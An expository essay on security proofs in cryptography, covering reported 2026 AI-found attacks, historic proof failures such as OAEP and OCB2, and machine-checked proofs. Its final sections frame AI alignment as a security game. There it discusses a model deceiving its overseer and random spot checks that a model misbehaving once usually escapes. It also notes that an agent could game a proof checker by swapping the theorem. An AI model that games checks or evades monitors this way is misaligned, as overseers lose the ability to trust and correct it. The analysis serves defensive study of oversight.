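In 2026 AI systems began to find attacks on cryptographic schemes. The first prominent case was HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. On 28 July Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had attacked HAWK successfully. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the model used two public keys of HAWK-256, a small version that HAWK's designers had published as a challenge, to recover keys that can sign messages. This took a few hours on one server. Another team, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, attacked HAWK by a different mathematical method.

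The challenge keys served the purpose Naor intended for such contests, since anyone can check whether a recovered key signs messages correctly. The attack still takes exponential time at the key sizes proposed for real use, but it roughly halves the number of bits of security. Longer keys would restore the lost security but make HAWK less efficient. Efficiency was its main attraction, so the attack removed much of the reason to standardise it. No deployed system used HAWK.

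On the same day, Anthropic announced an improved attack on AES-128 reduced to 7 of its 10 rounds, the first improvement since 2013. The attack needs the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages, more than anyone could ever collect. The assumption that held up better in July was also the older one, as AES had been under attack since the late 1990s and HAWK for only a few years.

In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler, 18-page proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a month later. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some constant δ > 0. The new algorithms take 2^(o(n))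 steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than n.

Such a running time can still grow much faster than any polynomial. For example, 2^(n/log n) is about 2^100 for n = 1,000. The refutation therefore does not show that P = NP, and standard cryptographic theorems do not depend on the hypothesis.

It also does little against ordinary ciphers. To find a cipher's key with a 3-SAT algorithm, an attacker has to write the whole encryption as a formula, with roughly one variable for each logic gate. A cipher with a 128-bit key might need 30,000 gates. Even an algorithm that took 2^(N/100) steps for N variables would need 2^300 steps, far more than the 2^128 it takes to try every key.

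CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's refutation has led to attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a panel of 21 cryptographers who came together in November 2026 to assess such discoveries.

### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

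CIRG's main subject was a set of four papers, with machine-checked proofs, that Anthropic published on 30 November. One of them gives a quantum algorithm for module lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes cryptography faster and keys shorter. NIST's new standards for key agreement and signatures, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on module lattices. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that, until then, the most practical attacks essentially ignored this structure, and analysts treated module lattices as if they were as hard as general ones.

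A module lattice consists of k components of degree n. Ignoring polynomial factors, CIRG gives the running time as

n^(poly(k)·log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k is fixed, this is n^(O(log n)), which theorists call quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than every polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential function. Against an attack whose cost is exponential in n, doubling n doubles the bits of security. Against a quasi-polynomial attack, the bits grow only with the square of log n, so doubling them from n = 256 takes an n of about 2,500.

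The formula alone does not determine how many steps the attack takes at n = 256, the degree that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. If the exponent were exactly log_2 n, the attack would take 256^8 = 2^64 steps, which is feasible for a well-funded attacker with ordinary computers. If the exponent were 16 times as large, it would take 2^1024 steps. CIRG estimated, with help from AI models, that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of the two standards and under assumptions that favour the attacker. The older attacks need vastly fewer operations and are already infeasible. The larger versions of the standards gain security by raising k while n stays at 256, so the formula's slow growth in n does not directly describe how much harder they are to attack.

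Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that these structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is impractical. The usual assumption survives if taken literally, because it rules out only polynomial-time attacks and the algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time. But Aaronson's reading is closer to how people used the assumption. They chose structured lattices because they believed the best attacks take exponential time, and for quantum attacks that belief was wrong. The worst-case link doesn't protect against the new algorithm either, because for module lattices it leads only to the hardest lattices with the same structure, and the algorithm applies to those lattices too.

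Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" but have no practical consequences today (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*). CIRG expects the attack to improve but does not know whether it will ever come close to being practical. It still recommends moving to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources.

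Other findings in the same papers strengthened a hardness assumption. Anthropic reported no better attack of any kind on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on systems that use structured or unstructured lattices. Three of the four papers support the security of lattice cryptography, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

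### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December three US agencies, including the NSA, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography, but the NSA told owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The next day NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that this assurance seems to concern only the published lattice research, and that NIST did not name any affected algorithm.

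On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each company, while testing models it had not released, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These discoveries have no connection with the lattice papers and leave NIST's post-quantum standards unaffected. The companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

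Neither statement identifies the mathematics. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes these curves but not RSA, and the agency now accepts a combined method it used to advise against. Soghoian adds that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken, in the cryptographer's sense.

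The list is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Matishak and Martin point out, none of the algorithms on it had approval for national security systems, and the guidance contains no statement that anyone has broken them. But the NSA's sudden acceptance of the combined method is harder to explain without a new attack. Valsorda's inference is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is correct, an assumption that had withstood about forty years of study failed within months of AI systems becoming good at mathematics, and an assumption's age is a less reliable guide to its security than the July results suggested.

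### What AI attackers change

None of these discoveries requires a new definition of security or invalidates the reductions. An AI model is a program that runs in a certain number of steps, so a definition that covers every PPT adversary covers it too, as Zhang observes. Its trained weights can count as the precomputed advice that many definitions already allow. If an AI system invents an attack that a much simpler program then carries out, the definition also covers that program.

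The discoveries change how likely particular assumptions are to be true. The weaknesses reported in the joint statement had always existed, so any theorem that assumed otherwise already gave less protection than its users believed. Theorems stated in Rogaway's way protect users only while nobody can solve the underlying problem, and until recently only a few thousand human specialists were in a position to try. The same applies to any theorem about AI systems that rests on a hardness assumption.

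When AI searches for an attack on a scheme and fails, this can raise confidence in the scheme, by an amount that depends on how good the search was. Suppose a cryptographer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a practical attack exists. If a search had a 50 per cent chance of finding such an attack if one existed, and it finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 5 per cent. If the search had a 90 per cent chance, the estimate falls to about 1 per cent. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to report which systems resisted their models and how much effort they spent on each. Without this information, outsiders cannot judge how good the searches were.

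Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, is optimistic about AI testing of hardness assumptions. She argues that confidence should come from surviving rigorous scrutiny, that AI improves this scrutiny, and that slowing research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products of a type usually built on structured lattices, so she has an interest in people staying calm about these assumptions. Her argument is sound for assumptions that survive, but it does not help people whose recorded messages depend on one that fails.

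### Combining two assumptions

Designers can protect against a failed assumption by using two schemes at once. Cryptographers call this a hybrid scheme, which is unrelated to the hybrid argument in proofs. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random string s of the same length, encrypts m ⊕ s with the first scheme and s with the second, and sends both ciphertexts. Both m ⊕ s and s are uniformly random on their own, so an attacker who breaks only one scheme learns nothing about m.

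The reduction is short. Suppose A wins the chosen-plaintext game against the combination, and B wants to win it against the first scheme. B generates keys for the second scheme itself. When A submits m_0 and m_1, B picks a random s and submits m_0 ⊕ s and m_1 ⊕ s to its own challenger. It receives an encryption of m_b ⊕ s, adds its own encryption of s, and passes both to A. This is exactly what A would see in the real game, so B can repeat A's guess and wins just as often. The same argument works for the second scheme with the roles exchanged. For every A there are therefore adversaries B_1 and B_2, about as fast as A, with

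Adv_hybrid(A) ≤ min(Adv_1(B_1), Adv_2(B_2)).

The hybrid is secure if either assumption holds, and nobody has to know which.

This simple version fails if the attacker has a decryption oracle, even when each scheme alone withstands such attacks. The attacker keeps the first half of the challenge, replaces the second with its own encryption of a known string t, and asks for the decryption. The oracle returns (m_b ⊕ s) ⊕ t, and the attacker removes t to get m_b ⊕ s. A second query that keeps the other half reveals s and therefore m_b. Practical hybrids avoid this by running two key agreements and deriving one key from both results and the messages that produced them, so changing either half changes the final key. Signatures are easier to combine. The signer attaches one of each kind, and the receiver accepts only if both are valid, so a forger has to forge both.

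The second scheme requires extra computation and bandwidth, and it helps most if the two assumptions are unlikely to fail together. If each had a 5 per cent chance of failing and the failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.25 per cent. RSA and elliptic curves would be a poor pair because a large quantum computer would break both. CIRG therefore recommends hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and wants NIST to standardise more public-key systems of different designs, even if they are less efficient.

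Martin reports that ML-KEM now protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, usually together with an older algorithm. The most widely available combination pairs it with X25519, which uses a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, ML-KEM is already this combination's only protection against anyone who can carry out the new attack.

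## How systems with security proofs have failed

A scheme with a security proof can fail even if its hardness assumption is true and its reduction is tight. The proof may contain a mistake, the security game may leave out something that real attackers can observe, or the analysis may treat a real component as an ideal one. Each of these problems has occurred in widely used cryptography.

### Mistakes in the proof

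For several years, the standard way of encrypting with RSA had a security proof with a missing step. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, which builds an encryption scheme from any trapdoor permutation, a function f that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can invert. To encrypt a message x, the sender picks a random string r and uses two hash functions, G and H, to compute

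s = G(r) ⊕ (x followed by a block of zeros),
t = H(s) ⊕ r.

The ciphertext is y = f(s, t). The receiver inverts f to get s and t, recovers r as H(s) ⊕ t, computes G(r) ⊕ s, and accepts the message only if the result has the expected zeros.

Cryptographers widely believed that this scheme was provably secure against chosen-ciphertext attack, in the random oracle model, for every one-way f. In such a proof, B has to answer decryption queries without knowing the secret, so it watches the adversary's hash queries. An adversary that has not asked for G(r) and H(s) has almost no chance of getting the zeros right. B therefore checks whether any pair of r and s that the adversary has asked about encrypts to the submitted ciphertext.

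In *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), Shoup pointed out that this method can fail once the adversary has the challenge ciphertext. The challenger made the challenge from some string r* and computed G(r*) itself. If the adversary can turn the challenge into a different ciphertext that also uses r*, the real receiver will decrypt it, but B will wrongly reject it because the adversary never asked for G(r*).

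Shoup's example is an adversary that can invert f. It recovers s* and t* from the challenge, picks a non-zero string Δ, and submits f(s, t) with

s = s* ⊕ (Δ followed by zeros),
t = t* ⊕ H(s*) ⊕ H(s).

The receiver computes H(s) ⊕ t = H(s*) ⊕ t* = r*, so the zeros are still in place and the result is x* ⊕ Δ. The adversary gets the secret message x* from this result. This adversary inverts f every time, but B cannot use it to invert f, because the adversary's hash queries reveal s* but not t*. Shoup also constructed an imaginary world, like that of Impagliazzo and Rudich, in which f is one-way but OAEP is insecure, so no black-box proof can cover every one-way f.

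This was not an attack on RSA, where s* makes up most of the input and B can calculate the rest. With the public exponent 3, for example, the unknown t* satisfies (2^k·s* + t*)^3 = y* mod n, where k is the length of t* in bits, and an algorithm by Don Coppersmith finds small solutions to such equations. *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, by Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, then gave a proof for every exponent. RSA with OAEP is therefore secure in the random oracle model, though Shoup remarks that this is "essentially by accident, rather than by design". The repaired proof is also too loose to guarantee much for 1024-bit RSA. Shoup proposed a variant, OAEP+, that is about as efficient and has a complete proof for any one-way f.

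Bellare and Rogaway correctly proved that OAEP is plaintext aware, which means roughly that nobody can make a valid ciphertext without knowing the message inside. The gap in their argument was the next step, where they stated without proof that plaintext awareness implies security against chosen-ciphertext attack. Their version of plaintext awareness implies security only against lunchtime attacks, in which the adversary can use the decryption oracle only before it sees the challenge. A 1998 paper strengthened the definition enough to make the implication true, but nobody proved that OAEP meets the stronger definition.

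A similar mistake had worse consequences for OCB2, a fast method of authenticated encryption that Rogaway published in 2004 with a security proof. It became part of an ISO standard in 2009. OCB2 uses a component called XEX*, which is secure only if the surrounding scheme follows certain restrictions that OCB2 sometimes breaks. Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed that an attacker who sees the encryption of just one message, and knows almost all of that message, can forge another. Other researchers soon found ways to decrypt messages too, and Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, combined the results and proposed repairs with new proofs. They understood that ISO was withdrawing the scheme. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying". The attacks do not work against the earlier OCB1 or the later OCB3.

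For both OAEP and OCB2, the theorem about the component was correct, but the step from the component to the whole scheme was wrong. That step is easy to skip because each part already has its own proof.

### What the game leaves out

In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that a secret key can leak through the time a computer takes to use it. The simplest way to compute c^d mod n, where d is the secret key, goes through the bits of d one at a time. It squares the running result at every bit and also multiplies by c if the bit is 1. A 1 therefore takes longer to process than a 0, and timings for many different values of c can reveal d. Other attackers measure a device's power consumption or the radio waves it emits.

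A proof of security under chosen-ciphertext attack does not rule out timing attacks. In the game that defines this kind of security, the decryption oracle returns only the decrypted message, but someone attacking a physical device can also measure the running time, which depends on the key. The theorem remains true of the algorithm, but it does not cover attackers who have this extra information.

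Cryptographers responded by adding such information to their definitions. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes a popular rule for programs called the constant-time policy. It assumes that the attacker sees which way the program goes at every branch and which memory addresses it uses. In some versions, the attacker also sees the size of the numbers in any arithmetic operation whose duration varies. A program satisfies the policy if these observations do not depend on its secrets. The method above violates it because a bit of d determines whether the program multiplies.

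The policy has to hold for the machine code that runs, and ordinary compilers can break it by adding branches that the programmer did not write. Researchers have therefore proved that some compilers preserve it, including Jasmin and a slightly modified version of CompCert. A later extension of Jasmin protects against a stronger attacker, who can also read what a function leaves in its working memory when it finishes. The compiler adds code that overwrites this memory before the function returns.

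Such definitions cover every way an attacker could use the observations they list, but the list comes from known attacks. A program can satisfy the constant-time policy and still leak its key through power consumption. In *Another look at security definitions*, Koblitz and Menezes (2013) examined definitions for signatures, secret-key encryption and leakage resilience (security when some of the secret leaks), and concluded that even elegant definitions miss many types of attack.

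### Hash functions that are not random

The proofs for OAEP and Schnorr signatures treat hash functions as random oracles. In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed that a scheme can be secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function.

A simplified version of their construction adds a trap to a secure signature scheme. Before signing a message m, the signer runs m as a program on m itself and publishes the secret key if the output equals H(m). If H is a random function with 256-bit values, H(m) is independent of the program, so each message triggers the trap with probability 2^-256. An adversary that tries 2^80 messages triggers it with probability at most 2^-176. But if the signer uses SHA-256 for H, the adversary can submit a program that computes SHA-256. Its output always equals H(m), so the adversary gets the key at once. The full construction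 also keeps the signer's running time within a polynomial limit.

Nobody would build such a scheme, and most practitioners went on using random oracles, especially for the Fiat-Shamir transformation, which turns an interactive proof into one that a prover can publish for anyone to check. The prover computes each of the verifier's random challenges by hashing the conversation so far, as in Schnorr signatures. The transformation is sound in the random oracle model, meaning that nobody can feasibly use it to prove a false statement. In the early 2000s researchers found protocols for which it fails with any real hash function, but they had designed these protocols to fail. Canetti's view was that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way", according to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025).

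Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, found the same failure in a standard protocol that people were using. The protocol is based on GKR and lets a prover show that a program produces a certain output on a secret input. Blockchains depend on proofs of this general type to check work done by outside computers. The prover first commits to the program by hashing it, and further hashes determine which parts of the computation the verifier checks.

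In the interactive version, the verifier picks these checks at random after the prover has fixed the program, so the program cannot compute them in advance. With Fiat-Shamir, however, the program can contain the code of the hash function. The attacker gives the program its own hash as the secret input. Whichever hash function is used, the program can then compute which checks will follow and adjust its internal values so that the checks succeed even though the claimed output is false.

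Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that they could take any program and any output, rewrite the program without changing what it computes, and then "prove" that the new version had produced that output. Knowing what a program computes is therefore not enough to trust a proof about it, because security also depends on how the program is written.

Polyhedra, a company that offered a version of the system, quickly released a patch based on the researchers' suggestion. Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev later found another defence. Both defences require the program to be less complex than the hash function, so that it cannot contain that function's code. This limits which programs the system can handle, and Rothblum warned that other attacks may exist. A general proof without random oracles also seems out of reach. No black-box reduction from a game-based assumption can show that a single hash function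 works for all three-message proofs in which the verifier sends only random challenges.

Experts disagree about how dangerous the attack is. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, considers the situation still highly contrived and doubts that it will lead to practical attacks. Justin Thaler told Quanta Magazine that ordinary programming errors worry him more in the near term. Canetti thinks the attack is probably serious, because someone could hide the malicious code in a complicated program, and Yogev believes that thieves could use it to steal money. The attack is a greater threat to a service that accepts programs from strangers than to one that runs a single program that many people have inspected.

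### The dispute over what proofs are worth

*Another look at "provable security"* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2007) argues that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and produces confusing and misleading papers. In some of its examples, an informal argument gave good reason to reject what the formal "proof" suggested.

Goldreich's *On Post-Modern Cryptography* was a fierce reply to an early version of their paper. He argued that rigour matters more in cryptography than in any other discipline, because the behaviour that harms a system is almost always behaviour its designer did not expect. Other fields can rely more on experience, since they mostly deal with normal behaviour or with deviations already seen. He saw a flawed proof as a reason to analyse more carefully. He also argued that a proof can replace a complicated new assumption with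 a simple old one, in answer to the objection that every proof assumes something, so one might as well assume the whole system is secure.

Koblitz continued the quarrel in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Katz (2007), in *The Koblitz Controversy*, thought the journal should not have published the article, but conceded that Koblitz's earlier papers with Menezes contained some valid points. In a comment on Katz's post, Boaz Barak objected most to Koblitz's apparent hostility to formal definitions, arguing that definitions let people refine one another's work and that no scheme was perfect when first proposed. Damgård, in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, said that both theorists and practitioners often overlook or misunderstand what a security proof means for real systems.

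A middle view is that a proof is mainly useful for narrowing down where analysts should look for flaws. If a scheme with a proof fails, the fault must lie in the reasoning, the definition, an idealised component, a hardness assumption, or the way someone built or used the scheme. Analysts can check these one at a time, but they have no such list for a scheme without a definition or proof. This supports Goldreich's case for rigour. But Koblitz and Menezes were right that a proof can mislead, because it can also discourage people from looking for flaws. Inoue and Minematsu note that cryptographers widely trusted OCB2 because of its proofs, and its flaw went unnoticed for fourteen years.

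### Proofs that a computer checks

Shai Halevi observed two decades ago that cryptographers "generate more proofs than we carefully verify", and suggested that computers could help. Barthe surveys the tools that followed. In EasyCrypt, one of the most widely used, the user writes each security game as a short program with random choices. The adversary is a procedure that these programs call, and the proof may assume nothing about its code. EasyCrypt then checks a sequence of games step by step. For most steps, the user has to show that two programs that start in matching states also finish in matching states unless a failure event occurs. A separate argument bounds the probability of that event.

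Machine-checked theorems have the same form as those on paper, with one bound on probabilities of success and another on B's running time. A checker given the full claim for OAEP would have rejected the unproved step from plaintext awareness to chosen-ciphertext security. It would also have required OCB2 to meet the conditions on XEX*. Barthe reports that researchers later extended the security proof of RSA-OAEP to machine code and developed a way to check that the compiler had not introduced branches that depend on secrets.

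Most tools check the bound on probabilities but not the one on running time. *Game Hopping in Lean* (Dziembowski, Fabiański and colleagues, 2026) presents Hopscotch, a system for the general-purpose proof checker Lean. Hopscotch records a proof as a list of steps, then uses a general theorem to construct B and calculate the bound from them. The paper uses it to check Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali's tree construction of pseudorandom functions for any number of levels, whereas an earlier machine-checked proof covered only three. But the user still has to confirm that B is efficient. Without this, the bound on probabilities means little, because a B that tries every key nearly always succeeds.

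Writing proofs for a checker used to be very slow, because they must include every detail that a paper proof leaves out. Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2026) report in *ShannonProver* that the proofs for ML-KEM took more than ten experts one or two years. Their system uses AI agents to write EasyCrypt proofs. Given only the definitions and the final theorem, it completed a proof for ChaCha20-Poly1305, an encryption method that protects web traffic, in about five hours and for about $420. Ma and colleagues estimate that the original proof took experts several months, though no record of the effort survives. Much of the speed comes from the underlying AI model, Opus 5, which finished the same proof in eight hours without most of what the system adds to it.

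This works even if the AI is untrustworthy, because EasyCrypt rejects invalid proofs. An agent could still cheat by replacing the theorem with an easier one, so Ma and colleagues did not let it change the theorem or the supplied definitions, which cryptographers had written.

Machine-checked proofs can also establish properties of ordinary software without a reduction to a hard problem. For example, a theorem might state that no input up to a certain size can make a program crash with a memory error, provided the program runs in a single thread. This would hold even if an attacker chose the input, but the theorem would not cover longer inputs or multiple threads.

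A proof checker such as EasyCrypt cannot determine whether a theorem describes the security that users need. It would accept a proof that a cipher which outputs its messages unchanged never reveals its key, because that statement is true. It would also accept a correct proof that ignores timing or assumes a random oracle. People still have to compare the definition with the real system, even when nobody needs to read the proof.

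## Writing the security game for a trained AI system

A security theorem about an AI system would need the same parts as one about a cipher. In *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, the opening slides of an MIT course, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) propose defining trustworthiness in machine learning the way cryptographers define secrecy, then proving that particular systems meet that definition if some assumption holds.

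For alignment, the obvious adversary is the trained model itself. A game could run as follows.

1. The developer trains a model M with a stated amount of computation, rewarding it according to some scoring rule.
2. The overseer, meaning the people and tools that judge the system, tests and inspects M, then accepts or rejects it.
3. If the overseer accepts M, it goes to work and takes q actions, some of which the overseer may check.
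4. M wins if the overseer accepted it and at least one of its actions is unacceptable.

The guarantee would be that for every model M that needs at most t steps per action,

Pr[the overseer accepts M, and M then does something unacceptable] ≤ ε.

An overseer that rejects everything meets this condition, so a second one is necessary. The overseer must, with high probability, accept models that behave well and do useful work. Cryptographers call this kind of requirement completeness.

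As in cryptography, calling M the adversary does not imply that it has any wish to win.

| Part of the game | Cipher | Trained AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | An outsider's algorithm | The model, or any model that training might select |
| Bound | Running time and oracle queries | Computation in training and in use, memory, number of actions |
| Challenger | Honest users with a secret key | Training, testing and monitoring |
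| Winning condition | A correct guess or a new signature | Unacceptable behaviour after acceptance |
| Security parameter | Usually the key length | No agreed equivalent |
| Assumption | A well-studied problem is hard | No agreed equivalent |

### Where the parts fit badly

A cipher's designer can deny the adversary everything except what the game allows, but an AI developer builds the adversary, M, in order to use it and has to give it the information and tools its work requires. Each tool or piece of information makes M more useful and also gives it another way to win the game.

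Bounding computation helps less here than in cryptography. It protects a cipher because the key lets honest users decrypt with far less computation than an attacker would need. In the alignment game, the bound t must be large enough for M to do its job, and the overseer may have less computation than t or less skill than M. Asymptotic statements also help little, because a developer deploys a model of one particular size. The number of actions matters a great deal. If a model does something unacceptable once in a million actions, and its copies together take a billion actions a day, they will take about a thousand unacceptable actions every day.

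In the earlier games, the challenger knew something the adversary did not, such as a key, a hidden bit or the factors of n. The overseer has no secret of this kind. M's training data may have included descriptions of the tests, and M may predict the overseer's judgements better than the overseer can predict M's behaviour.

However, the overseer controls M's circumstances, so it can rewind M, as the security proof for Schnorr signatures rewinds the forger. A developer can save a model's state, run it again with one input changed, and compare the results. Real cryptographers don't have this power over a forger, because they can't rewind a human criminal or a program on someone else's computer.

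The overseer can also keep its own random choices secret. Suppose it checks each action with probability 1 per cent and decides which ones only after M has acted. A model that misbehaves 300 times escapes detection with probability 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A model that misbehaves once escapes 99 per cent of the time, so spot checks are a poor defence against a single disastrous action. Spot checks also work only if the overseer recognises misbehaviour, so an overseer weaker than the model needs other methods, such as debate between AI systems. Inspecting a model's internals has computational limits too.

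Cryptographers can make a scheme safer by raising the security parameter, which adds a little work for honest users and a great deal for attackers. Nobody knows of a quantity that does this for alignment. Increasing the size of the model strengthens the adversary. Repeating the checks looks more promising, but it may help less than it does in cryptography. Repetition makes cheating in the zero-knowledge proof about squares almost impossible because each round is a fresh chance to catch the cheat, whatever happened before. Forty AI monitors trained on similar data may all miss the same kind of misbehaviour, in which case using forty is no better than using one.

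The assumption is the hardest part to fill in. A reduction would have to use any model that wins the game to solve some hard problem, but it is difficult to see what hard problem a model solves by misleading its overseer, since misleading people is often easy. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan list other assumptions that cryptographers use, for example that only a limited number of parties collude or that certain hardware is trustworthy. These carry over to AI more easily. A guarantee might assume that two separately trained models do not coordinate, and experiments could at least look for counterexamples. A developer could also assume that training never produces a model that deceives the overseer, but this would make the theorem easy to prove and of little use.

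### Harm has no formal test

In the forgery game, the challenger runs a public algorithm to check whether the adversary's signature is valid. There is no such algorithm for deciding whether an AI system's behaviour is acceptable, and Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan list this gap among the main difficulties of alignment. They want a formal version of "doing what humans want" that remains stable under optimization and still works as systems become more capable. A definition that matches people's intentions in ordinary cases may stop matching them once a capable system searches for behaviour that satisfies it.

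*Lecture 18* of the same course (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026) explains that the problem already arises with programs that label pictures. The usual security definition starts from a picture x that the program labels correctly. The adversary adds a change δ, up to a size limit, and wins if the program mislabels x + δ. The limit is meant to ensure that the picture still shows the same thing, but it is a poor test of this. Stickers on a stop sign exceed any plausible limit, although the sign remains a stop sign. But without a limit, the adversary could repaint the stop sign as a yield sign, and no program could do well. The definition should allow every change that leaves the object the same, but nobody has a formal test for "the same object".

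A method that Goldwasser and others published in 2020 avoids the problem by changing the goal. The adversary may submit any picture, and the program may abstain from labelling it. The program must seldom abstain on ordinary pictures, and on the adversary's pictures it must, with high probability, either be right or abstain. To decide, it looks for two labelling rules that both fit all the training data but give the new picture different labels. If it finds such a pair, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the label that all the fitting rules agree on. As long as the true rule is among those it considers, that label is correct, because the true rule fits the training data too. Rules that agree on a large enough training set seldom disagree on ordinary pictures, so the program seldom abstains on them.

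An AI system could similarly refer doubtful cases to a person. But in the alignment game, the overseer would have to decide which cases are doubtful, because M is the adversary and cannot be trusted to abstain. The guarantee also depends on the true rule being among the candidates. That may be a fair assumption for pictures of road signs, but nobody knows how to write down a set of candidate rules for acceptable conduct that certainly includes the right one.

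Another option, borrowed from signatures, is to widen the winning condition until a computer can check it. The forgery game counts even a forged signature on gibberish as a win, so nobody has to define a harmful forgery. A developer could likewise count every network connection outside an approved list as a win for M, whether or not it does damage. A guarantee for that game would cover all harm that requires such a connection, but not harm done by permitted means, such as bad advice that somebody follows. Widening the condition also interferes with legitimate use more than it does for signatures, because many useful tasks need connections that nobody foresaw when writing the list, while no honest user needs a forged signature on gibberish.

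### A model of AI systems with an undefined harm predicate

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) leaves the test for harm undefined and builds the rest of the theory around that test. It represents an AI system as an "AIOracle", which learns in r rounds. In each round, one algorithm selects data from an enormous set called the source, and a second uses the data to update the model. After training, the algorithm INFER takes the model, a user's prompt and a context, such as the developer's instructions or retrieved documents, and produces a result. A predicate φ(prompt, context, result) is true if the result is correct, useful and harmless.

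Two games use this predicate. A system is p-complete if, for every PPT algorithm B that chooses a prompt and a context without seeing the model, φ is true of the result with probability at least p. In the security game an adversary chooses the prompt and may have further powers, which the definition lists: seeing the model, querying it, supplying the context, or altering the training data. The adversary wins if φ is false, except in trivial cases. For instance, someone who trains a model to believe that elephants can fly should not win because the model then says so. A second predicate, ψ, identifies these cases. The adversary's advantage is

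Adv = Pr[the adversary wins] − (1 − p).

If p = 0.95 and the adversary wins 8 per cent of the time, its advantage is 3 per cent, because the system might have failed 5 per cent of the time anyway. A system that gives bad results 80 per cent of the time therefore counts as perfectly secure if no attacker can make it worse.

This is reasonable, since Villa and colleagues define security as protection against malicious actors other than the model itself. The challenger trains and runs the model honestly, and the adversary is always an outsider. If training has produced a model with a bad strategy, the only sign of it is a low p, so completeness is the more important of the two definitions for alignment. It is also more demanding than Villa and colleagues' description of it as the case without an adversary suggests, because B can be any efficient algorithm, including one that searches for prompts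 likely to cause trouble.

They state that φ is "not implementable". If a user asks "what is my next meeting?" and the system replies that it is the one after the current meeting, the answer is correct but useless. No known algorithm detects such failures in general. What counts as acceptable also depends on the application, and users, developers and regulators may disagree about it.

If φ is undefined, the challenger cannot determine who has won, so nobody can run the game as written. People can judge many results themselves, but not, for example, whether a million-line program contains subtle sabotage. The claim that a system is secure in this sense therefore cannot be falsified in the way that the claim that factoring is hard can. Leaving φ undefined also obstructs reductions. In the encryption proof, B obtained information about its own problem by checking whether A's guess was right.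 A reduction that turned an AI system's failures into solutions of a hard problem might also need to detect a failure, which B cannot do if it cannot compute φ.

One of the paper's theorems avoids this obstacle. Suppose φ is true exactly when two simpler predicates φ_1 and φ_2 are both true, for example "harmless" and "helpful". A "creative" module produces results that should satisfy φ_2. A "boring" module reads the prompt and the result, and accepts or rejects according to φ_1. The combined system outputs the result if the boring module accepts it and an empty result otherwise.

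The proof is a reduction. Given an adversary A against the combined system, it constructs one adversary against each module. The adversary against the creative module trains a boring module itself, if A needs access to one, so that A sees a complete system. The adversary against the boring module trains a creative module, runs A to get a prompt and a context, computes the result, and submits the prompt and result together. If the combination fails, at least one module must have failed, so

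Pr[combination fails] ≤ Pr[creative module fails] + Pr[boring module fails].

The proof never evaluates φ. It only uses the fact that if "φ_1 and φ_2" is false, at least one of the two is false. In the completeness game, the system's probability of success p satisfies p ≥ p_1 + p_2 − 1, where p_1 and p_2 are the modules' probabilities of success. Two modules that are each right 99 per cent of the time therefore make a system that is right at least 98 per cent of the time. Both modules must work, unlike the two halves of a hybrid encryption scheme, because each is responsible for a different requirement.

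The paper's proof sketch omits the case where the creative module gives a helpful but dangerous answer and the boring module correctly rejects it. Neither module has failed, but the user receives an empty result, which is not helpful. The inequality holds only if φ counts an empty result as acceptable in such cases. This convention is sensible for dangerous requests, but for innocent requests that the creative module happens to answer dangerously, it would let a system that outputs nothing pass as complete.

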